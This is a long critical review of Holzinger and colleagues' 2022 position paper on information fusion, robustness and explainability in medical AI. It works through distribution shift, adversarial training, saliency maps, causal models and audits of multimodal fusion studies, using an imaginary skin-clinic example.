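# Andreas Holzinger and colleagues on information fusion for robust, explainable and trustworthy medical AI (2022)

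## The 2022 paper and the problem it addresses

Medical artificial intelligence consists of computer models that learn from patient data and then help with diagnosis, prognosis or the choice of treatment. Most of these models use machine learning, which means they adjust a very large set of internal numbers until their output fits past cases, rather than following rules written by a doctor. By 2021 some had outperformed doctors on particular tasks, mostly in reading images, but getting them to work in ordinary hospitals was proving harder.

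In *Information fusion as an integrative cross-cutting enabler*, Holzinger, Dehmer and colleagues (2022) argue that a medical model has to be robust, so that its output stays correct when conditions change, and explainable, so that a doctor can see what the output is based on. They propose to achieve both through information fusion, which here means combining several sources of data with recorded medical knowledge.

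### The authors and the publication

Andreas Holzinger, the first author, is a computer scientist with a doctorate in cognitive science. When the paper came out, he headed the Human-Centered AI Lab at the Medical University of Graz in Austria and was visiting professor of explainable AI at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Canada. In 2022 he became full professor of digital transformation in farm and forest operations at BOKU, a university specialising in natural resources and life sciences, according to its profile page *Andreas Holzinger*. He has long studied human-in-the-loop systems, in which a person contributes to, checks or corrects a model's learning or decisions.

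The eight co-authors come from different fields. Matthias Dehmer and Frank Emmert-Streib work on networks, and together they founded a specialism that Dehmer, Emmert-Streib and Shi (2017) describe in *Quantitative Graph Theory* as measuring the structure of complex networks with numbers. Igor Jurisica, in Toronto, is a computational biologist whose group builds databases of protein interactions. Isabelle Augenstein, in Copenhagen, studies language processing, and Rita Cucchiara, in Modena, studies computer vision. The other three work on explainable AI. Wojciech Samek, in Berlin, co-wrote the software for a well-known method that colours the parts of an image by their contribution to a model's output. Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, in Granada, has combined neural networks with expert knowledge in the form of graphs, and Javier Del Ser works in the Basque Country. The paper's causal section relies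 heavily on outside work, and its main diagram comes from another team.

The journal *Information Fusion* received the manuscript on 23 June 2021, accepted it on 23 October and published it online on 12 November. The article is on pages 263 to 278 of volume 79, dated 2022.

### What goes wrong outside the laboratory

Holzinger and his co-authors begin by saying that even the best models of the time generalise poorly, have difficulty with small training sets and are sensitive to small changes in the input. Experts find the most promising ones hard to interpret. The most important fault, in their view, is that these models cannot infer what causes what.

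An imaginary skin clinic, for example, trains a model on several thousand photographs of moles, each with a biopsy result, to distinguish benign moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The model gets an excellent score on photographs the clinic held back for testing. A hospital in another city then installs the same model.

The excellent score depends on the assumption that all cases, in training and in use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. The cases are not independent if, say, the clinic counts six photographs of one patient's mole as six cases. They are not identically distributed if the second hospital uses a different camera, has different lighting, or treats older patients or patients with darker skin.

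Holzinger (2021), in *The Next Frontier*, a solo paper that covers much of the same ground, gives the formal version. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the expected loss

E[L(x, y; θ)], where the pairs (x, y) come from a distribution D.

In the skin clinic, x is a photograph, y is the true diagnosis, and L is a penalty that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The expectation E is an average over D, the clinic's own mix of patients, cameras and habits. The second hospital has a different mix, D′, and a small average loss under D does not guarantee a small one under D′. The first clinic cannot detect this problem with its own test, because the held-back photographs also come from D.

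A change in the mix of patients can do damage even if the model recognises moles exactly as well as before. Suppose it catches 90% of melanomas and correctly clears 90% of benign moles. In a specialist clinic where 300 of 1,000 suspicious moles are melanomas, it raises 340 alarms and 270 of them are right, about four in five. Among 1,000 moles that members of the public photograph at home, perhaps 20 are melanomas. The same model now raises 116 alarms, of which 18 are right, fewer than one in six. (The numbers are invented; the arithmetic holds for any test.)

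Holzinger and colleagues use a similar case, a smartphone melanoma classifier that the public would use as a first screening step. They are right that a system's designers must know who will use it, but their account of the consequences is muddled. They write that the phone app should keep its false negative rate low, whereas a system for radiologists should aim at a high true positive rate. Those aims are the same, because the two rates always add up to one. They also give invasive treatment as a special reason to avoid false negatives, although it is mainly a reason to avoid false alarms. The real difference between a phone app and a specialist's tool is how many false alarms are acceptable.

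Medical data can violate the i.i.d. assumption over time as well as between places. Patient populations, laboratory instruments, treatments and the understanding of disease all change, so a model can become outdated even in the hospital where it was trained. Holzinger and colleagues use this variation to explain why systems that reportedly outperformed humans in one health-care system can do much worse in another. It also helps to reconcile two of their statements that otherwise conflict. They write in the abstract that AI outperforms humans at certain tasks, but in the discussion section that it matches human experts on standard cases and still cannot beat specialists.

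The model in the second hospital lacks robustness, a term that covers two kinds of change. One is a perturbation, a change to the input that should not alter the correct answer, such as blur, noise, or an edit that someone made to fool the model. The other is a change of population, such as the switch to the second hospital's patients. In his 2021 paper Holzinger defines robustness by the first kind only, as the property of giving unperturbed results from perturbed input. The 2022 paper describes a lack of robustness mainly as an inability to adapt to a changing environment, but it also discusses deliberate attacks under the same heading. A model that handles one kind of change may not handle the other. For example, it may give steady answers to blurred copies of the clinic's own photographs and still fail on skin types that were rare in its training data.

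Holzinger uses "explainability" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech, to mean technically marking the parts of an input or a model that contributed to a result. For a photo of a mole, this is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. If the highlights fall on the mole's border, the dermatologist may be reassured. If they fall on a ruler that the clinic's staff lay beside suspicious moles, the model has probably learned to detect rulers, and it will make mistakes in a hospital that doesn't use them. An explanation can therefore reveal a lack of robustness before it causes errors, but only if the map is accurate and somebody reads it correctly. Holzinger has a separate term, causability, for how far an explanation gives a particular person causal understanding.

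The complaint about causes extends beyond rulers. A model can use a regular link between a picture and a diagnosis to predict one from the other, but that does not mean it can predict the effect of an intervention, such as removing the mole or changing a drug. A correlation in past records may have arisen for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

The last two basic terms, modality and information fusion, describe the proposed remedy. A modality is one kind of data. The skin model has a single modality, photographs, while the dermatologist also knows the patient's age and family history, feels the mole, and may have a tissue slide or a gene test. Information fusion means giving the model several modalities together. Holzinger and colleagues use the term much more broadly than its usual sense of merging measurements. They include expert knowledge, such as a graph of which proteins interact,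 and even the exchange of explanations between a doctor and a machine. This breadth lets one term cover all the paper's topics, but it also makes the central claim harder to test, because the failure of one kind of fusion doesn't show that the others fail.

### How the argument runs

In the body of the paper, Holzinger and colleagues discuss three "frontier research areas". For each, they ask what the problem is, why it matters in medicine, how researchers could attack it, what properties a solution should have, and what practical benefit would follow.

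1. **Complex networks and their inference.** No single type of data captures everything relevant to a complex disease, so researchers should link genes, proteins and clinical findings in networks and study the structure of those networks.
2. **Graph causal models and counterfactuals.** Models should represent what causes what, which would let a doctor ask what would have happened to this same patient had something been different.
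3. **Verification and explainability methods.** A human expert should be able to check on demand whether a result is correct and whether the reasons behind it are sound.

Fusion is supposed to join the three. In the skin clinic, this might mean combining the photograph with gene measurements and a network of known interactions in one record. A causal graph would then separate the influences of sunlight and skin type from that of the camera, and the dermatologist could see which part of the record had driven the diagnosis. Holzinger and colleagues do not work through such a case. Their short section on the "unified view" mostly surveys promising techniques: ways to fill in missing sensor readings, models that combine CT scans with other patient data, and methods that put a model's reasoning into words.

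Holzinger and colleagues leave open how the three areas depend on one another. In the introduction, they treat robustness and explainability as prerequisites for discovering causal relationships. In discussing the third area, they write that the lack of both has much to do with a failure to grasp cause and effect, and that causal methods are part of the remedy. These statements may both be true, but a laboratory with money for only one project would still need to know where to begin. Holzinger and colleagues respond that no single approach is enough and that all the disciplines must advance together, through repeated cycles of design and testing with users.

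Ethical and legal questions arise in all three areas. Holzinger and colleagues write that future systems must be ethically responsible and legally compliant. They call this imperative in the abstract but give it no section of its own. They discuss privacy most fully, and concede that fusing many kinds of data, as they propose, can make patient confidentiality a larger problem. They mention several technical responses, including "privacy distillation", in which patients decide how much to disclose and the model works with what they provide. Their example is a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In the conclusion, they add that Europe needs more experts who understand both medicine and AI, with practical training in ethics and law.

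Holzinger and his co-authors call the article a position paper, and it contains no experiment. They did not train a model, compare a fused system with an unfused one, or test explanations on doctors. Their closest thing to an original result is a network of 1,862 proteins around two proteins of medical interest, which they got by querying an existing database. It shows what a biological network looks like, but it is no evidence that a model with access to the network would diagnose patients more reliably. Support for the paper's claims has to come from the more than 230 other works it cites.

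### Did the European Union rank these two properties first?

In the introduction, directly after the list of faults, Holzinger and colleagues write that the European Union has declared explainability and robustness "the most important properties for successful medical AI". They cite no source for this premise.

The obvious place to look is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which the authors bring up a little later in connection with trustworthiness. An independent group of experts, appointed by the Commission, presented the guidelines on 8 April 2019 after a public consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The group named seven requirements:

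- oversight by people, who keep the power to make informed decisions
- robustness in the technical sense, together with safety
- protection of privacy and sound management of data
- transparency about the system, its data and its decisions
- fairness, which includes access for people with disabilities
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability for what the system does

The Commission's summary does not rank the seven requirements. Robustness and safety share one requirement. Explanation comes under transparency, along with traceability and the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. The guidelines cover all kinds of AI and have no separate list for medicine. The EU's later AI Act describes the seven requirements as non-binding.

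On a more generous reading, robustness and explainability both appear near the top of the document, though neither is ranked above fairness or autonomy. The experts also described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. As Wellnhofer (2022) recounts in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, they based the guidelines on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability". Wellnhofer's own view is that a medical system's goals may have to be traded off against one another, depending on the people involved and the context, which is hard to reconcile with any fixed ranking.

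The claim probably comes from a different document. Holzinger wrote almost the same sentence about trustworthy AI in general in his 2021 paper, and there he did cite a source, *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a technical report from the Commission's in-house science service. Its abstract calls robustness and explainability "key elements for a future regulation" of AI. But "key" is weaker than "most important", and the report is about AI in general. It opens with a notice that its contents imply no policy position of the Commission. Hamon and colleagues also write that the topics they discuss cover only some of the requirements for trustworthy AI.

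The claim is therefore an overstatement. EU bodies treated robustness and explainability as important, and one report by Commission scientists put them in its title, but none of these documents ranks them first for medicine. Holzinger and his co-authors themselves chose to build a programme around these two. That may well be a good choice, given what can happen to the skin model in its second hospital, but it needs to be defended on medical and technical grounds. It also gives fairness and privacy less attention than the expert group's list would warrant.

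## Robustness to perturbation and its link to explanation

Holzinger and colleagues call robustness the most important property of AI and the one current systems most lack. But they use the word to discuss several different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

### Shift, shortcuts and adversarial examples

The most common fault in hospitals is probably distribution shift, as when the skin model moved to its second hospital. Holzinger and colleagues list four lines of research on working without the i.i.d. assumption. Transfer learning reuses a model on a new task, domain adaptation adjusts it to a new setting, and lifelong learning keeps updating it. They also include adversarial training, which is an odd choice because it is meant to protect a model against small, deliberate changes to its input. In addition, they mention models that estimate their own uncertainty and can warn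 a doctor when new patients differ from the training data.

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the collected data but has no medical connection to it, like the ruler beside a suspicious mole. Researchers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Holzinger and colleagues give examples from PASCAL VOC, an image-recognition contest, where models recognised ships by the water around them and horses by a copyright watermark. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2020) describes a medical example. X-rays from an intensive care unit may carry the department's tag, and a model that relies only on the tag will classify many very ill patients correctly. The errors appear when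 the model moves to a hospital that labels its films differently.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model err. In the 2021 journal version of their study, Han and colleagues suggest that people might do this to commit insurance fraud, if insurers let a model approve claims, or that a drug company might do it to make tumours appear to shrink on follow-up scans. Holzinger and colleagues leave it to a human expert to judge whether a given attack is plausible where the data originate. This is sensible, since a hospital has more reason to expect images from a new scanner than deliberately altered ones.

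### How a tiny change can reverse an answer

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the simplest account of adversarial examples. A linear model multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose such a model classifies photographs of 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive total means melanoma. One photograph scores +0.4.

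An attacker now subtracts 0.01 from the brightness of each pixel with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to each pixel with a negative weight. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that is about two and a half of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but there are 10,000 of them, so the score falls by 1.0, from +0.4 to −0.6, and the answer changes from melanoma to benign. In general the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the change per pixel, m the average size of a weight and n the number of pixels, so larger images are easier to attack.

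Random noise of the same strength changes the score far less. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.01 (0.0001 times the square root of 10,000). A model can therefore pass a test on noisy photographs and still fail against an attacker.

Deep neural networks are not linear, and the linear account doesn't fully apply to them. Goodfellow and his co-authors assumed that a network is almost linear near any given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by calculating exactly how a network's output changes along a line from an image to its adversarial counterpart. The output was less linear in that direction than in a random one. The arithmetic still shows how invisible changes can add up, but it doesn't fully explain why medical image networks are vulnerable.

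### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ], where the pairs (x, y) come from D.

Here δ is the change to the image and ε is the limit on its size. The computer can't find the worst change exactly, so it searches for a bad one. In Han and colleagues' procedure, it finds the direction that would increase the loss for each pixel, moves every pixel by 0.0025 in that direction, cuts any total change above 0.005 back to that limit, and repeats this ten times. It then adjusts the model's parameters so that the altered image gets the correct label.

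The average is still over D, the clinic's own mix of cases. The model is trained on slightly altered versions of the clinic's photographs, and the formula does not include patients from other hospitals.

The formula suggests why such training might affect explanations. For a very small ε, the most an attacker can add to the loss is roughly ε times the sum of the model's sensitivities to the individual pixels, ignoring their signs. To reduce that sum, training has to make the model insensitive to most pixels. In the linear example, the absolute values of the weights add up to 100, and they would have to add up to less than 40 for a score of 0.4 to withstand a change of 0.01 per pixel. A saliency map shows these sensitivities, so it should become cleaner, but the pixels that remain highlighted need not be the medically relevant ones.

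Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022) measured this effect on microscope images of kidney cancer using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing). Adversarial training lowered the AUC on clean images from 0.960 to 0.954. The retrained model still reached 0.951, 0.944 and 0.932 under weak, medium and strong attacks. On a second task, the AUC on clean images fell further, from 0.782 to 0.754.

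### A bound on the error for new cases

Holzinger and colleagues write that developers can guarantee performance only for models proven robust. They cite a theorem from the 2012 journal version of Xu and Mannor's *Robustness and Generalization* (2010).

The theorem concerns learning algorithms, and the letters ε and δ have new meanings in it. Before looking at the training data, divide all possible cases, each with its correct label, into K cells. An algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if the model's loss on any new case differs by at most ε from its loss on a training case in the same cell. Suppose the n training cases are i.i.d. and the loss never exceeds M. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

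|expected loss − training loss| ≤ ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The bound limits the gap between the error on new cases and the error in training, but both errors can still be large. For example, a model that answers "benign" for every mole is always right on benign moles and always wrong on melanomas. If these two classes are the cells, K is 2 and ε is 0, so the model counts as perfectly robust even though it misses every melanoma. With 2,400 training images and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.06, so one can be 95% confident that the error rate on new moles from the same clinic will be within six percentage points of the training error rate.

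The bound is hard to apply to a useful image model because the number of cells, K, is so large. Xu and Mannor show that ε is again 0 if a model's answer never changes within some distance of each training image, but the cells must be small enough to fit within that distance, and it takes an enormous number of them to cover all possible photographs. With only 10,000 cells and 2,400 images, the bound is already 2.4, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* that K can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. They proved a tighter bound that depends mainly on how many cells the training data occupy, which helps if the cases cluster in a few cells.

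Neither version covers the second hospital, because both assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. The theorem therefore offers no guarantee when hospitals differ or change, which is the main reason Holzinger and colleagues raise robustness. Xu and Mannor also treat cases that depend on earlier ones, as in a time series, but that is a different departure from the i.i.d. assumption. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) notes that a model may generalise well without coming from an algorithm that is robust in this sense. Xu and Mannor did prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalisation, but only in the limit of ever more data.

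### Does robust training improve explanations?

Holzinger and colleagues link robustness to explanation by claiming that medicine needs both, that explanations help to check robustness, and that robust training improves explanations. Each claim could be true without the others. The claim about training is the easiest to test, because researchers have run the experiments.

Holzinger and colleagues rely on a 2020 workshop paper by Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*. Margeloiu's team used images from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 images of skin lesions. They selected equal numbers of melanomas, ordinary moles and benign keratoses (harmless growths), with 2,400 images for training and 897 for testing. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, both in the ordinary way and adversarially.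 They then compared the saliency maps by eye, preferring those that highlighted the lesion rather than the skin around it. All the maps they show are for images that the model classified correctly.

The adversarially trained networks gave sharper maps, some of which picked out colour changes within the lesion, a common sign of melanoma. Other maps highlighted hairs or dark regions, or were noisy. Retraining a network with only the random seed changed, which sets the order of the training images, noticeably altered the maps. The attack strength in training that produced the best maps also depended on the image and the mapping method. Plain sensitivity maps usually looked best at strengths between 3 and 5. A method that covers patches of the image worked well at 4.5 but not at 3.5, and Grad-CAM, a coarser method, worked best at 1.5.

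This much freedom lets a researcher choose the setting whose map looks most like what a dermatologist expects, regardless of what the model relies on. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They say that the method is not ready for real use, that the images show only one skin type, and that the robust model was less accurate. Holzinger and colleagues repeat the favourable result but mention none of these limits.

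Han and colleagues provide better evidence, because they asked six radiologists to score the maps. The researchers compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with "dual batch norm", which gives the network separate settings for rescaling its internal signals for real and altered images. They used about 191,000 chest X-rays, 917 knee MRI scans and 888 lung CT scans. Each radiologist scored maps for 100 images of each type, from 0 (no relation to the disease) to 5 (points clearly to it).

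| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial, dual batch norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, and random noise alone doesn't explain it. When Han and colleagues trained models on X-rays with random noise added, one radiologist gave the models' maps average scores of 1.14 and 1.35, against 2.14 for adversarial training. Still, even the best averages are middling on a scale where 2 means a "doubtful" moderate match and 3 a "definite partial" one.

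The raters were probably not independent either. The preprint credits six of the study's authors with the reader tests, including one who helped devise the study. Since the ordinary maps looked almost like noise, a rater could easily have guessed which model produced which map.

Han and colleagues also report that adversarial training with dual batch norm did not reduce accuracy. On lung CT the AUC was 0.955, against 0.952 for ordinary training. On chest X-rays it rose from 0.798 to 0.853 for an enlarged heart, but fell from 0.857 to 0.794 for pneumonia and from 0.865 to 0.791 for a collapsed lung. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the chest X-ray test had only 202 scans and the significance threshold was a strict 0.001, so a real loss is still possible. In the kidney-cancer study, dual batch norm gave good protection but did no better than ordinary adversarial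 training.

The most informative test used 22,433 chest X-rays from another institution. The robust model did about as well overall as the ordinary one, but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. On the original data, it had been better at detecting an enlarged heart. Han and colleagues suggest that the two collections differ in pixel brightness and that robust training needs more data. Whatever the reason, the model's resistance to attacks gave it no advantage on X-rays from a new institution. This is good evidence against treating robustness as a single property.

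None of these scores measures whether a map is faithful, meaning it marks what the model used. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *SCAAT*, tried to measure this for a variant of adversarial training that alters only the pixels with low saliency. They scrambled the most salient regions of an image, then the least salient, and compared how far the model's score fell. On microscope images of lymph nodes, the ratio of the first drop to the second rose from 78 with ordinary training to 1,030, with no loss of accuracy. But the method trains the model to ignore changes in low-saliency regions, and ignoring them raises the ratio. Margeloiu and colleagues had rejected measures of this kind because altering the input reveals less about a model trained to withstand alterations. Robust training makes maps clearer to human readers, but it is uncertain how much more faithful it makes them.

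### Can explanations reveal a lack of robustness?

Explanations can sometimes reveal shortcuts. Saliency methods exposed the watermark in the horse pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues recommend their own maps for this sort of "bug-fixing" during development.

Saliency maps are much less useful for distribution shift. Suppose the skin model relies on the redness of a lesion, and the second hospital's camera makes reds darker. The model's answers get worse, but the map still correctly highlights the lesion, because it shows only where the important pixels are and not how the model uses them.

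A suspicious heat map is also hard to interpret. If it highlights hairs, the model may be using them, or the highlighting may be an accident of one training run. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that heat maps did worse than clinicians at locating disease on chest X-rays. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make it harder for users to recognise wrong predictions.

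### Does medicine need both?

Hardly anyone disputes that medicine needs robust models, but the need for explanation is more controversial. Holzinger and colleagues call explainable and verifiable models an "absolute necessity", primarily for legal reasons, and write that nobody will deploy an AI method unless a human expert can check its results on demand. This was already untrue when they published it, since *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices cleared or approved by the US Food and Drug Administration used black-box models such as deep learning. It warns against requiring explanations for these devices, because the explanations would have to come from a second method applied after the fact.

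In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current methods are unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and reduced bias that supporters hope for, because the explanations themselves can fail. They recommend rigorous validation on both the developers' own data and outside data, and advise against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

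In the skin clinic example, validation is the more direct check because a test on 1,000 moles from the second hospital would reveal a drop in accuracy whether the cause was a ruler, a camera or an unfamiliar skin type. A saliency map might help identify the ruler as the cause.

Defenders of explanation can reasonably reply that validation gives an average over a group of patients, while a doctor has to decide about one. Validation also measures a failure without identifying its cause, and it goes out of date when patients or equipment change. Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism concerns current methods and individual decisions, so a developer could accept all of it and still use maps to look for shortcuts. Cinà et al. (2025), who assess seven arguments in the debate, write that explanation techniques are too numerous and varied for a straightforward answer.

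The two camps partly agree. Holzinger and colleagues also want developers to state which groups of patients their validation covers, and to give a confidence estimate for each patient instead of only an overall accuracy. The camps disagree mainly over whether a hospital should refuse a well-validated model whose outputs can't be explained. The evidence from medical images suggests it should not, at least if the explanation available is a saliency map. A review from April 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, still finds explanations unstable, often unfaithful to the model and insufficiently tested in clinics.

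## Fusing data and medical knowledge

Fusion gives a model more sources to learn from, whereas adversarial training changes how it learns from one kind of image. Holzinger and colleagues expect several types of data to make up for what any single type misses. They also expect recorded medical knowledge to guide a model where data are scarce or incomplete. They want explanations to draw on several sources, since most methods at the time explained only one.

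### Where the sources meet

Suppose the skin clinic adds each patient's age, family history and gene test to the photographs. It can combine them at different stages, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, define as follows:

- **Early fusion** puts the raw data, or features that people have chosen by hand, into one list and trains a single model on it.
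- **Intermediate fusion** gives each source its own network, which condenses it into a set of learned features, and trains these networks jointly on the combined features.
- **Late fusion** trains a separate model for each source and combines only their predictions. If the photograph gives a 70% chance of melanoma and the gene test 30%, a simple average is 50%.

Late fusion still works if a patient has no gene test, but it can't learn that a gene variant matters only in moles with a certain appearance. Intermediate fusion can learn this, but it needs more training data and is the hardest of the three to interpret. Early fusion is easier to interpret when clinicians have chosen the features, but it works poorly if a data source is missing. Of the 86 intensive-care studies in the review, 54 used intermediate fusion, 14 early and 9 late.

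This is awkward for a programme meant to combine robustness with explanation, because the most popular design is the least transparent. Holzinger and colleagues mention data and feature fusion only briefly, as a way to fill in missing sensor readings, and don't discuss the conflict. Yang, Ye and Xia touch on it in *Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* (2022), published in the same journal. They write that stacking several types of brain scan "like a sandwich" does not make a model explainable, and suggest forcing the model to keep a recognisable representation of each type.

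### Adding recorded knowledge

Recorded knowledge usually takes the form of a graph. In an interaction database, the nodes are genes or proteins, and edges connect those that interact. In an expert knowledge graph, specialists choose the nodes and edges. For moles, they might link an irregular border, uneven colour and asymmetry to melanoma. A model could then detect these features first and use them to classify the mole, so the dermatologist would see which features it had found. Holzinger and colleagues cite a method of this kind, X-NeSyL, which Díaz-Rodríguez and others published in 2021, but it was tested on monuments rather than patients.

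Their best medical evidence is about breast cancer. Groups of interacting genes were better than single genes or predefined gene groups at predicting whether a tumour would spread, and the groups were similar across studies. Holzinger and colleagues acknowledge that interaction data are noisy and that many interactions are temporary or occur only in certain tissues. Keeping only the interactions that several detection methods agree on removes errors but also many real interactions.

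Their own network links AKT1, a protein involved in cell growth and sugar metabolism, with BTK, which certain immune cells need to develop. It contains 1,862 proteins and 2,324 direct physical interactions between them. Holzinger and colleagues recommend mice for follow-up experiments because about 98% of the interactions are conserved in mice, compared with 33% in rabbits and none in flies, worms or yeast. (Rabbits and mice are about equally distant relatives of humans, so the gap probably has more to do with how well the database covers each species.) They chose tissues in the same way. Fat, lung, spleen and bone each contain 81–85% of the interactions, and heart and brain only about half.

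This is a sensible use of a database, but the network is not a causal model. Only 437 edges point one way and 84 point both ways. The other 1,803, or 78%, have no direction, so they show that two proteins bind but not which one affects the other. Even the directed edges don't show how large an effect is or what it does to a patient.

### From a network to a causal model

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable:

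X_r := f_r(causes of X_r, U_r)

U_r stands for all the unmeasured influences on X_r. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so the equation cannot be reversed. Replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value represents an intervention on that variable.

As an invented example, let X1 be a patient's steroid dose and X2 the rise in their blood sugar, in arbitrary units:

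X1 = U1
X2 = 2 X1 + U2

The patient has X1 = 1 and X2 = 3. A risk model flags every case where X1 + X2 is at least 3. This patient's total is 4, so the model flags the case. The doctor wants to know whether the model would have flagged the patient without the steroid.

A common kind of counterfactual explanation changes one input and holds the others fixed. With X1 at 0 and X2 still at 3, the total is 3 and the model still flags the case. But without the steroid, the patient's blood sugar would have risen less. The causal calculation allows for this in three steps:

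1. **Abduction:** Use the observations to work out this patient's unmeasured influences. Here U1 = 1 and U2 = 3 − 2 = 1.
2. **Action:** Replace the first equation with X1 = 0.
3. **Prediction:** Recalculate with the same U2, which gives X2 = 0 + 1 = 1.

The total is now 1, and the model no longer flags the case. The simpler method would have wrongly indicated to the doctor that the steroid had no effect on the flag.

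The causal answer depends on the U terms being independent of one another, which means that no unmeasured factor affects both the dose and the blood sugar (no hidden confounding). Suppose the severity of the illness, H, determines both. Doctors give sicker patients more steroid, so X1 = H, and the illness itself raises blood sugar, so X2 = 2H + U2. The hospital's records would look the same, but withholding the steroid would leave X2 at 3, and the model would still flag the patient. No one could tell from more records of the same kind which set of equations is right.

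Medical data often violate the assumption in this way, because doctors choose treatments according to how ill their patients are and don't record everything they notice. Holzinger and colleagues accept that, with such biases, causal inference from observational studies is infeasible without strong assumptions, which have to come from prior medical knowledge. They recommend analyses that imitate a randomised trial, and tests of whether an effect or a prediction carries over to other populations. The need for assumptions is their strongest argument for fusing data with knowledge, since somebody has to decide which arrows to draw, and a network in which most edges have no arrows is of little help with that decision.

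### Does fusion make models more accurate?

Most of the evidence on fusion is about prediction. Of the intensive-care studies in Yang and colleagues' review, 44 predicted death, and only four made predictions tied to a particular treatment, such as dialysis.

Fusion usually improves accuracy a little. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024), a review of 432 papers, examined 48 of them closely and found an average gain of 6.2 percentage points in AUC over single-modality models. In intensive care, Yang and colleagues report an average relative gain of 4.4%, or about 3.5 points for a model that starts at 0.80. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (Feng, 2026), the most careful of these audits, covers 177 studies. In about 89% of them, the multimodal model beat the best single-source model the researchers had tested. The median gain in AUC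 was 0.042, or about four more correctly ranked pairs of patients in every hundred.

Part of even this gain may come from weak comparisons. A fair test of a model that combines a scan, blood values and patient history needs a separate model for each. Feng found an average gain of 0.046 where researchers had built all the separate models, against 0.080 where at least one was missing. For 78 of the complete studies, Feng also calculated that leaving out the strongest single-source model would have raised the average gain from 0.046 to 0.108. The largest gain in the audit, 0.532, came from a study of 18 patients whose image-only model had an AUC of 0.26, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing that model's ranking would have given an AUC of 0.74 without any fusion.

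Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025) reached a more negative result in *Fusion or Confusion?* They rebuilt 19 published fusion methods and tested them on nine datasets, four of them medical, with the same tuning procedure and cross-validation throughout. None reliably beat a simple design that feeds each source's features into a standard network. The best method had only about a 30% probability of beating that design by more than one percentage point. Multimodal models also failed to reliably beat the best single-modality model. None of the original papers reported systematically tuning their models' settings or testing their gains for statistical significance, which may explain their more optimistic results.

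Whether a new source helps depends largely on what the model already has. In Feng's audit, the median gain was 0.127 when the single-source model had an AUC of 0.70 or less, but only 0.023 when it was above 0.90. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) found that scans and gene-activity data added little, and inconsistently, to clinical information about lung and kidney cancer, which already included tumour stage, a powerful predictor. A gain of 0.02 may not justify an extra scan or gene test. Only three of Feng's 177 studies measured the cost or burden of acquiring the additional source, and none tested its model prospectively, on patients as they came in.

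### Does fusion make models more robust?

There is less evidence on robustness, and it is more mixed. Only 8 of the 86 intensive-care studies tested their model on outside data, and only 6 dealt with patients who were missing a whole modality. Feng found that gains were about as large in studies that had checked them at another site or in another population. That is mildly encouraging for the skin clinic's second hospital, but the gains are only relative to a single-source model, and both models could still do worse there than at the first hospital.

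When the cancer researchers removed tumour stage and related variables, all their models performed worse, but the multimodal ones declined less. Holzinger and colleagues hoped for this benefit, where one source partly compensates for the loss of another. *Handling missing modalities in multimodal survival prediction for non-small cell lung cancer* shows its limits. Hiding the clinical variables from a model that also had CT scans and tissue slides barely affected its predictions, but hiding the CT scans made them clearly worse, and the other two sources could not compensate.

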